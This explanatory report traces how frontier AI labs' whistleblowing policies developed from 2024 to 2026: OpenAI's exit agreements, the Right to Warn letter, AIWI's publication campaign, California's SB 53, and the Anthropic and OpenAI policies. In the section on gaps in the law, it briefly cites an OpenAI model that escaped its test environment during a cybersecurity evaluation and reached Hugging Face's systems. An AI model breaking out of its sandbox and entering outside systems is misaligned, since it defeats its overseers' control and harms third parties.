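# Whistleblowing and raising-concerns policies at frontier AI labs

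## 2024: OpenAI's exit agreements, the Right to Warn letter and the first published policy

A whistleblowing policy sets out who may report what and to whom, how the company handles reports and how it protects the people who make them. Most large companies have one, intended mainly for fraud, harassment and breaches of law. At frontier AI labs, the few companies that build the most capable AI models, the policy must also serve employees who believe that a model is dangerous. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after a dispute that spring over contracts that forbade departing staff to criticise the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that supports AI insiders, counts OpenAI as the first frontier lab to publish its policy.

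### The gap in the law

Staff at these labs are usually in a position to see a risk before anyone else. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that they are much better placed than a regulator to detect a danger, because AI develops quickly and few outsiders understand its technology and culture.

US law protects such employees unevenly, with no general whistleblower statute for the private sector. In 2012, the Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law* counted at least 18 federal statutes that protect workers in particular private-sector jobs, including the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts, which deal with corporate and financial misconduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial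 and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes, for example, that the general statute in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, covers employees who report a breach of any law or regulation, internally or to the government, but not those who report a serious public safety risk that breaks no law.

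Many of the risks that worry AI researchers are of that kind. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They argue that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

The gap matters more because most US employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. An employee who gives a safety warning that no statute covers has little protection against retaliation, which here means any adverse treatment for raising a concern, from dismissal to exclusion from meetings. According to LawAI, a company can also neutralise a whistleblower statute with a broad nondisclosure agreement, unless the statute makes such agreements unenforceable.

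### The exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper obtained the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that it contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbids current or former employees from criticising the company. The clause lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the ban would have covered criticism based on public facts, so it went well beyond protecting secrets.

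Departing employees had a financial reason to accept the clause and comply with it. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vests, or becomes the employee's own, over time. By Piper's account, a departing employee who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all of their vested equity. Nondisclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but it is uncommon for them to put pay that employees have already earned at risk.

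Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In a New York Times story republished by the NZ Herald, he valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Sayidali and colleagues put it at nearly $2 million. He later wrote that the paperwork and his correspondence with OpenAI made it clear he would lose the equity within 60 days.

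OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's story. A spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company described this as a change of policy. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then acknowledged the provision but said he had not known about it. Documents leaked to Vox a few days later cast doubt on that account. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, though he may have signed them without reading the clause.

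On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company would also drop the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and release former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

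OpenAI's release emails differed in their terms, according to recipients' accounts that the blogger Zvi collected in *OpenAI #8*. In some, OpenAI released the person from the clause, while in others it said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Jeremy Schlatter, who left when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, noticed that he could now criticise the company but apparently still could not reveal that he had ever been barred from doing so, and he asked HR for permission. Beth Barnes, of the model-testing organisation METR, doubted that an informal email had legal force, because the original agreement required both parties to sign any change. Piper, however, was confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the contract widely.

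Barnes also said that, in her experience, confidentiality agreements, rather than non-disparagement clauses, were the main restraint on criticism of the labs, because they cover anything a person saw on the inside. OpenAI had not withdrawn its confidentiality agreements. She also mentioned informal pressure, such as a lab's power to make life harder for a critic's former colleagues.

### The Right to Warn letter

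On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter on the problem of confidentiality, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME counted eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six, four of them still at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the current employees feared retaliation. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

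The signatories argued that the labs know a great deal about the capabilities and dangers of their systems, have only weak duties to share it with governments and have none to share it with the public. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements left them free to complain only to the companies "that may be failing to address these issues". They asked the labs to commit to four principles:

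1. The company will neither make nor enforce any agreement that prohibits "disparagement" or criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate for such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit.
2. The company will facilitate a "verifiably anonymous process" by which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with an appropriate independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
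3. The company will support "a culture of open criticism" and allow current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, the board, regulators or such an independent organisation, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests have appropriate protection.
4. If other processes have failed and a current or former employee then makes confidential information about risks public, the company will not retaliate against that person.

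In the fourth principle, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Until then, they wrote, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the principles. In the New York Times story that the NZ Herald carried, spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She added that staff already had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

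Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, replied more sharply in a post that Zvi reproduced. Achiam supported whistleblower protection in some form, but thought that confidential information from a frontier lab could be dangerous once public, and that the fourth principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose it on their own judgement. He also argued that labs had so far let their staff worry about AI risk in public on the understanding that they kept secrets, and that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they thought those researchers might expose a launch. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed on this last point. She replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing that she might delay the launch, and that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for concerns about its safety policy.

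"Carte blanche" overstates what the signatories asked for, because they attached a condition. But they did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, so in practice the employee would decide. Zvi, who was sympathetic to the letter, considered the first three principles uncontroversial but thought the fourth went too far, since no company's promise not to retaliate over leaked secrets would be credible. He preferred that an employee facing a true emergency break the rules and accept the consequences, though he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist that person.

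Hilton defended the principle on grounds of accountability. Labs make public safety commitments, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, but an employee who sees the company break one can tell only the company. OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in the spring of 2024 is a disputed example of what can happen when an employee raises concerns internally. Aschenbrenner said that he received an HR warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and that the company later told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. The official reason was a leak of information. The account is Aschenbrenner's alone, although Zvi had seen no denial from OpenAI more than a week after it appeared.

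Others thought the letter lacked detail. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), noted that the accompanying press coverage contained only one specific complaint. Kokotajlo said Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a joint safety board, which Microsoft denied. Newton conceded that the confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail.

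### The SEC complaint and the questions from Congress

In June 2024, a separate group of anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers used existing law to file complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. On 1 July they sent its chair a letter. According to the Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), they alleged that OpenAI's agreements had a non-disparagement clause with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. They also alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive the payments that federal law offers whistleblowers. They asked the SEC to inspect every such agreement, make OpenAI notify past and present staff of their rights, and fine the company for each improper contract.

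The whistleblowers' claim was based on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which bars companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the SEC. This made it stronger but narrower than any claim in the Right to Warn letter. Even if it had fully succeeded, it would have done little for an employee who wanted to warn the public about a dangerous but lawful model. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation.

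OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Outsiders could not check the first claim because the company had not yet published the policy.

Five U.S. senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to OpenAI on 22 July. They asked, among other things, whether it would give up the power to exclude critics from tender offers, the company-run sales in which staff could turn their equity into cash. Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, again except mutual ones, as NDTV (2024) reported. The next day Grassley (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, requested the revised agreements and the number of times staff had sought permission to talk to federal authorities. In response, an OpenAI spokesperson repeated that the company had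 voided the clauses in May and said that its policy protected reports to any national, federal, state or local agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

On 8 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked OpenAI for more detail about these assurances. Kwon had told the five senators about an "Integrity Line" for anonymous reports, introduced that March (OpenAI has since given the date as April). Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, what came of them and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who made one. Kwon had also pointed to the Employee Handbook, which prohibited retaliation. They asked which would prevail if the handbook conflicted with a signed employment agreement.

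### The policy of October 2024

The three-page policy that OpenAI (2024) published that October contains no figures on past reports and does not mention employment agreements.

The policy covers "OpenAI Personnel", which a footnote defines as officers, employees and extended workers. The definition does not mention former employees. Personnel have a responsibility to speak up about suspected misconduct or any violation of law, regulation or company policy, and the examples include accounting fraud, sexual harassment and AI safety. The policy goes further on safety than most US statutes because it includes breaches of company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. An employee who saw OpenAI skip a test required by its Preparedness Framework could therefore report this as misconduct even if no law required the test.

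Staff can report concerns to their manager, HR, the Legal team, or the Integrity Line, which is open around the clock and takes anonymous reports. Legal has the largest role. Any member of the team can receive a report of misconduct, and the team also has a dedicated email address for concerns and answers questions about the policy. This is ordinary corporate practice, but it can be awkward because the lawyers represent the company, and if the report is about a rushed launch, they may have helped to clear it.

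How OpenAI classifies a concern determines who handles it. Alleged misconduct goes to "dedicated functions" for investigation, and "certain categories" of report, which OpenAI does not name, go directly to the board's Audit Committee. Concerns about business or policy choices, which expressly include research plans and product launches, go to the teams responsible for the subject. An employee who thinks a launch is dangerous but cannot point to a broken rule may therefore end up raising the concern with the people who planned it, which is a milder form of the gap in US law.

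The policy's written protections are fairly broad. OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, even if it proves unfounded, and against anyone who takes part in an investigation. Anyone who retaliates risks dismissal. Personnel may not try to identify an anonymous user of the Integrity Line, and they remain free to report to the SEC or any other agency that enforces the law. But OpenAI promises confidentiality only "to the extent possible", offers feedback case by case and asks staff not to investigate concerns themselves.

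The policy does not fully meet any of the four principles. OpenAI had met most of the first in May, when it withdrew the exit terms, but the October text mentions neither disparagement nor equity. The policy partly meets the second. Current staff have an anonymous line, but no way to verify the anonymity, no direct route of their own to the board and no independent organisation to turn to. Former staff have no stated place in the system. On the third, the policy endorses open communication and permits reports to government agencies, but leaves out the public and independent experts.

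The text has no counterpart to the fourth principle, and OpenAI has since made clear that the omission reflects its position. When it published a revised policy in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it still distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and that confidentiality agreements continue to prohibit current and former employees from revealing them, subject to their right to make legally protected disclosures.

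## 2025: the campaign to publish, what each company disclosed, and the first laws

On 30 July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. OpenAI was still the only frontier lab with a public whistleblowing policy, and the campaign asked the others to publish theirs. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, leads the campaign. According to posts by AIWI, its backers include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, Transparency International, the Government Accountability Project and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Kokotajlo joined in August.

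### What the campaign asks for

AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main page, grades openness at three levels. A company reaches Level 0 if it discloses only that it has a policy, a general promise not to retaliate and a contact address. Level 1, the minimum AIWI demands, requires the company to publish the policy itself, so that outsiders can read whom and what it covers, how to report, who investigates, how long this takes, how to appeal, and what rights a reporter has to go to the authorities or the public. AIWI also wants companies to state clearly that the policy gives individuals rights they can enforce. If an at-will employee is dismissed after warning of a danger that breaks no law, such a right could be the only basis for a claim.

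Level 2 requires evidence of how the system performs. AIWI's examples include the number of reports, their outcomes, retaliation complaints, the share of reporters who later left the company, and surveys of whether staff know and trust the system. AIWI also asks for regular reviews, ideally by an outside auditor.

AIWI scored OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. All six reached Level 0, only OpenAI reached Level 1, and none reached Level 2.

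AIWI stresses that these scores measure openness, not quality. A company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show widespread retaliation. AIWI's description of Level 1 includes investigation and feedback timelines. OpenAI has a "Yes" at that level, though it told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that its policy set no specific timelines. AIWI treats the items on its list as examples, so the "Yes" shows little more than that the policy is public.

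The entry for Anthropic is probably out of date. In June 2026 AIWI's table still had "No" at Level 1, although Anthropic had published a policy in December 2025 and AIWI had counted it as a publisher that month. The "No" could instead reflect the scope of the public policy, which covers breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its rules on catastrophic risk. A broader policy on breaches of law and company standards remains internal. But AIWI has not given this as its reason.

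### What the companies disclosed

The Future of Life Institute surveys the companies for its AI Safety Index, which grades their safety practices about twice a year. The institute backs AIWI's campaign, so it is not neutral on whether companies should publish their policies. Its survey is still the best source on the policies that are still private, because the institute publishes the companies' own answers.

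The survey includes a question for companies with private policies about why they keep them private. In July 2025 xAI answered, "Only applies to xAI employees". This is a weak reason, since OpenAI's published policy also applies mainly to its own staff. xAI also said that its policy did not provide for anonymous reports and that management had to approve an investigation before it started.

xAI gave different answers in the Future of Life Institute's next survey, in late 2025. It now said that staff could report anonymously and that investigations did not need management's approval. But it listed only breaches of law as reportable, whereas in July it had also listed safety concerns that break no rule and pressure to compromise safety standards. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI changed its policy or just answered the survey differently.

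The other companies gave no real reason for secrecy in that survey. Anthropic said only that it expected to share more soon. Google DeepMind said its policy was already public and gave a link to Google's Code of Conduct. It also mentioned "several internal policies" on the subject. The Future of Life Institute did not accept the code as a public policy. Z.ai, a Chinese lab, declined to answer the whistleblowing questions. Meta was the only one of the five American companies that did not respond to the survey, according to Fortune (2025).

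In its answers, Google said it acknowledges a report within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that reporters may go to its leadership or to regulators if it misses a deadline. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune that Google's openness about its policy was an example of progress. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Google 0 out of 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 for giving feedback within three months, scores that are hard to reconcile with Google's answers.

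The 2026 edition collected evidence up to 3 June and added Mistral to the companies it graded. Meta took part this time. When asked why its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy was private, Meta replied that all its personnel could read the policy and that the public Code of Conduct summarised it. Meta also said it was developing a way to report catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. Those reports would go to the Chief AI Officer, among others.

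| Company | What outsiders could read by 3 June 2026 | Quality score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on reporting breaches of its RSP | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's Code of Conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Raising Concerns Policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of Conduct and harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | Statement that staff may take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies | 1.0 |
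| Mistral | Statement that it has a policy and an anonymous channel | 0.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Code of Ethics that mentions whistleblower rules | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | No policy found | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | No policy found | 0.0 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were the only labs in the index with a public whistleblowing policy in June 2026. The index does not grade Microsoft or Amazon, but it names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of large companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems, and says such companies publish annual statistics.

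The quality scores come from 29 items, most of them drawn from international standards and the EU's whistleblower directive. The institute gives zero where it has no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy as much as a bad policy. It also gives credit for survey answers, so a company can score well without publishing its policy. Google's private rules scored slightly higher than OpenAI's published ones because of Google's own description of them. No company scored any points for measuring how well its system works, which is the evidence required for Level 2.

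The institute considered Meta's score reasonable but thought the company's treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams undermined it. Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, wrote a memoir critical of the company, and Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement she had signed when she left. An emergency arbitration ruling prohibits her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

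### How strong the case for publication is

AIWI argues that whistleblowing policies contain procedures and legal guarantees, not trade secrets. This is convincing for Level 1. OpenAI's policy reveals nothing about its models, and no survey respondent claimed that publication would reveal a secret. The argument is somewhat weaker for Level 2, because a small lab may receive few reports on AI safety, and even a short summary could allow colleagues to guess who made them. Publishing only totals over several years would reduce that risk.

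According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* likewise describes executives' fear that staff would release secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, or that companies would become unmanageable. These objections concern what employees may disclose, and a company can take a strict view on that and still publish its whistleblowing policy.

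AIWI also points out that companies in other industries, including ASML, Tata Steel, Heineken and ABN Amro, publish their policies. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. These examples show that publishing is practical, but they are a weaker guide to what is normal for an American technology company, because most come from the Netherlands, where EU law already requires internal reporting channels.

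AIWI's claim that lab staff neither know nor trust their channels has the weakest support. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier labs and concluded that a "large share" did not know of or understand their company's system. It does not say how many people it interviewed, how it chose them or how large the share was. It also quotes an anonymous survey in which one respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them. People who distrust their employer are probably more likely to talk to a group that supports whistleblowers, so these accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The labs could find out by surveying their own staff, and could publish the results.

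There is better evidence that internal channels matter. AIWI cites a 2021 SEC report which found that about three quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first raised the matter inside their organisation. The figure comes from finance and covers only people whose information led to a successful case, but it supports AIWI's view that most insiders try internal channels first.

If most insiders report internally first, most retaliation cases will probably involve people who did so, even if reporting internally is no more dangerous than going to a regulator. Comparing the risks requires knowing what share of all reporters report internally. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 people raise a concern inside the company and 50 go outside, and that one in ten of each group suffers retaliation. Internal reporters would then account for 95 of the 100 cases. If the risk were twice as high for those who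 went outside, internal reporters would still account for just over 90% of cases. In both versions of this invented example, protecting only reports made to the government would leave out most of the people who suffer retaliation. Real cases are harder to sort because many people report both internally and externally, and it may be unclear which report provoked the employer.

Koch told Transformer that one company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, even though AIWI had offered its help before and after the launch. He did not name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately. The letter is not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company had a legitimate complaint, for instance about how AIWI had contacted its staff. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, answered Transformer's questions about publishing a policy.

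### California's SB 53

The campaign relied on persuasion, but California made some protections compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Anthropic publicly supported the bill. A year earlier, it had criticised the whistleblower provisions of SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed, in its letter supporting that bill.

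SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. According to METR's (2026) guide for lab staff, stricter rules apply to "large" developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 protects two kinds of report. One is a report that the developer has violated SB 53 itself. This covers a good deal, because the law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that these duties are binding, so whistleblower protection extends to any employee who reports a breach. Hilton complained in 2024 that an employee who saw a lab break its own safety commitments could tell only the lab. In California that employee can now tell the authorities,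 provided the commitment is part of the framework that the law requires.

An employee may also warn of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no rule. SB 53 protects these warnings only when they come from "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not protect a contractor, or an engineer on another team who notices the same danger. Sayidali and colleagues note that a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

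Large developers must also give covered employees a reasonable internal process for reporting anonymously. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) sets out what this involves:

- The company updates the reporter every month on the investigation and on any action it has taken.
- It gives its officers and directors a summary of reports and responses every quarter, but leaves out any officer or director whom the report implicates.
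- It tells covered employees about their rights. The law firm lists workplace postings, information for new and remote staff, and an annual written notice that employees must acknowledge.

Because of the quarterly summaries, a safety warning should reach the board even if the managers who received it don't want it to. But the public sees neither the summaries nor the policy. SB 53 does not require Level 1 or Level 2 transparency, so a lab can comply fully and still score "No" on both.

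Illinois has copied the whistleblower rules into its own act, SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act also requires faster incident reporting and, from 2028, annual audits by independent third parties.

### The EU and Congress

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 this has included breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if internal and official channels have failed or the danger to the public is imminent, which is similar to the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter. Its weakness, like that of most American statutes, is that it covers only concerns about breaches of law. In November 2025 the EU opened a secure online tool for reports about AI companies. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act lists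 publishing the whistleblowing policy on a company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture.

The United States still has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored the House version. The bill would protect employees who disclose any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. It would also bar contracts that force such disputes into private arbitration. PolicySoup's tracker page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed the bill as in a Senate committee in July 2026.

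In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In August, Sayidali and colleagues regarded this as the proposal's best chance of a vote and noted that the amendment would also protect contractors.

The main competing proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released the same month. It has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers, but it would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Employees in California could gain federal protection but lose some of their protections under SB 53, depending on how far the override reached.

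AIWI supports Grassley's bill but wants Congress to amend it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn that the bill could leave out evaluators contracted to test a lab's models and employees who report violations of state AI law. AIWI (2026) also proposes protecting people who go public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

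## December 2025 to March 2026: how the Anthropic and OpenAI policies work

Anthropic published its first whistleblowing policy in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic posted an update to its own in March. Anthropic's policy covers only breaches of its RSP, while OpenAI's covers almost any wrongdoing or danger. However, OpenAI reviews warnings about unsafe models less formally than complaints about misconduct.

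### Anthropic's channel for RSP breaches

Anthropic's channel began in 2024 as an internal one that let staff anonymously report a suspected breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive responsible for carrying out the RSP. One employee said the policy was a two-page document linking to an outside company's reporting platform, which staff could open from a personal device or after leaving Anthropic. When outsiders asked for details, the reply from inside Anthropic was that a published document means little unless staff treat the channel as a real option. That is fair, but at the time outsiders couldn't read the document or check whether staff saw the channel that way.

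AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the December version. Anonymous reports went through NAVEX, a commercial reporting system, to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), whom AIWI named as Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about the RSO's behaviour went to Anthropic's president. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, though it appeared to AIWI that research partners and outside evaluators could use the channel too.

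The March update expanded the reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally about a possible breach. Anthropic (2026) had released it to staff in February, the month it rewrote the RSP as version 3.0. The informal route is useful because the RSP is long and changes often. Anthropic issued four versions between late February and late May 2026, so an employee may well be unsure whether something counts as a breach under the current one.

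A formal report creates firmer duties than an inquiry. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 requires the company to investigate a report promptly, take proportionate corrective action if the evidence supports the report, and document both the report and the findings. The policy does not mention inquiries, so an employee who wants a record is probably better off filing a report.

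The RSO has a conflict of interest because the same executive approves decisions to deploy models, interprets the RSP, and receives complaints that the company has broken it. A complaint about a release will therefore often concern a decision that the RSO approved. The July RSP lets staff choose between the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. This is stronger than the December arrangement, which sent such complaints to another executive.

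The board also receives quarterly updates on all reports of possible breaches, including those the company found unsubstantiated. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and "may" also tell the public, though it has not promised to.

Anthropic's public policy covers only RSP breaches, so it may leave out concerns that SB 53 covers. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes the RSP as its voluntary safety policy. To comply with SB 53, it uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025. That framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for which the RSP sets no thresholds. An employee who learns that Anthropic skipped a cybersecurity test may therefore have a claim under SB 53 but fall outside the public policy. An employee who sees Anthropic break a promise that appears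 only in the RSP can use the company's channel, but SB 53 may not protect the report unless Anthropic also misled the public about the risk or the breach created a catastrophic danger.

Anthropic has not published its broader policies on misconduct. The Transparency Hub lists two other channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of Anthropic's services and a general forum for suggesting improvements. It describes only the RSP channel as anonymous.

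Little is known about how often staff use that channel. According to AIWI, Anthropic informally shared some information on its use during a review of the RSP with METR, but AIWI gives no figures. The RSP does not commit Anthropic to publishing any.

### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct is anything that breaks a law, regulation or company policy, or that endangers workplace health and safety. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. Examples include emerging risks from new capabilities and gaps in testing. On paper, this closes much of the gap that US law leaves for lawful dangers.

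For misconduct, OpenAI describes a conventional investigation:

1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns credible allegations to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security.
3. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
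4. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then agrees the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
5. OpenAI tells the reporter when it has resolved the issue and, barring extenuating circumstances, gives an update within 30 days of the report.

In some cases, including those about retaliation and harassment, OpenAI may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask whether they have suffered retaliation.

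None of these deadlines appears in the section on AI safety concerns. OpenAI prefers staff to raise such concerns first in ordinary work discussions, because resolving them takes a lot of context. But staff can go to the Compliance team at any time, either directly or through the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. Compliance then reviews the matter with subject experts. It may conclude that the right people have made, or are making, the decision. Otherwise it may escalate the concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises the leadership on severe risks), or to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI states that this process "is not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review has ended, but gives no deadline for doing so.

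Separate tracks make sense because many safety concerns are disagreements about a difficult judgement, and an investigator looking for a culprit would be the wrong person to settle them. But this does not explain the missing deadlines, since a company can acknowledge a report without judging its merits. An employee who reports a colleague's expenses can expect a reply within two business days, but there is no written deadline for replying to an employee who warns of a dangerous model.

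The review is also narrow, since its stated goal is to determine whether the right decision makers have acted on sufficient information. Compliance could close the case after finding that the decision makers knew of the danger, discussed it and released the model anyway.

OpenAI's new text is weaker in some respects than the October 2024 version. OpenAI no longer promises to send any category of report straight to the board's Audit Committee, and says only that it "may" notify the committee of serious allegations. It has also dropped the ban on trying to identify anonymous users of the Integrity Line, although it says it cannot access the metadata that would reveal who they are. A breach of an internal AI safety policy now counts as misconduct only if it was intentional.

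OpenAI's policy defines retaliation broadly, including subtle treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some such exclusion is unavoidable, because reporting a concern cannot exempt someone from criticism forever. But a bad performance review is also an easy way to punish someone, and the policy leaves OpenAI to decide whether a review was honest feedback or retaliation.

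OpenAI's policy lists leaking to the media and taking company documents outside OpenAI's systems as examples of misconduct, unless the law protects this. An employee who copies a test report at home to support a complaint could therefore be reported for misconduct.

Staff may report to any government body authorised to receive the information, including Congress, without telling OpenAI first. The policy mentions the California Attorney General's hotline for breaches of SB 53 and for potentially catastrophic safety issues. An EU appendix adds the Whistleblower Directive's protections for former employees and, in limited circumstances, for people who go public. It also requires OpenAI to get consent from anyone who files a report before revealing their identity, unless the law requires disclosure. The appendix's protections don't cover staff in San Francisco. OpenAI still had the January text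 on its website in July 2026.

### An example: a release without a required test

Suppose that a researcher believes the company has released a model without a safety test that its own rules require.

At Anthropic, the researcher must first work out whether the RSP has been broken. Under the July version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluations of every publicly deployed model, but it doesn't publish a new report for each release. It must publish a separate analysis when it deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A missing test may therefore be a clear breach or merely a delay, and the informal route could help the researcher find out which.

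If the researcher files a formal report, the RSO would normally receive it and decide whether the RSP required the test. Anthropic commits in the RSP to a prompt investigation but sets no deadline and does not specify what the reporter will be told. The board should learn of the report in the next quarterly update, even if the RSO has dismissed it. If the complaint is that the RSO knowingly approved the release without the test, a board member must also receive it. The RSP does not specify who would then lead the investigation, and it does not require the RSO to stay out of it.

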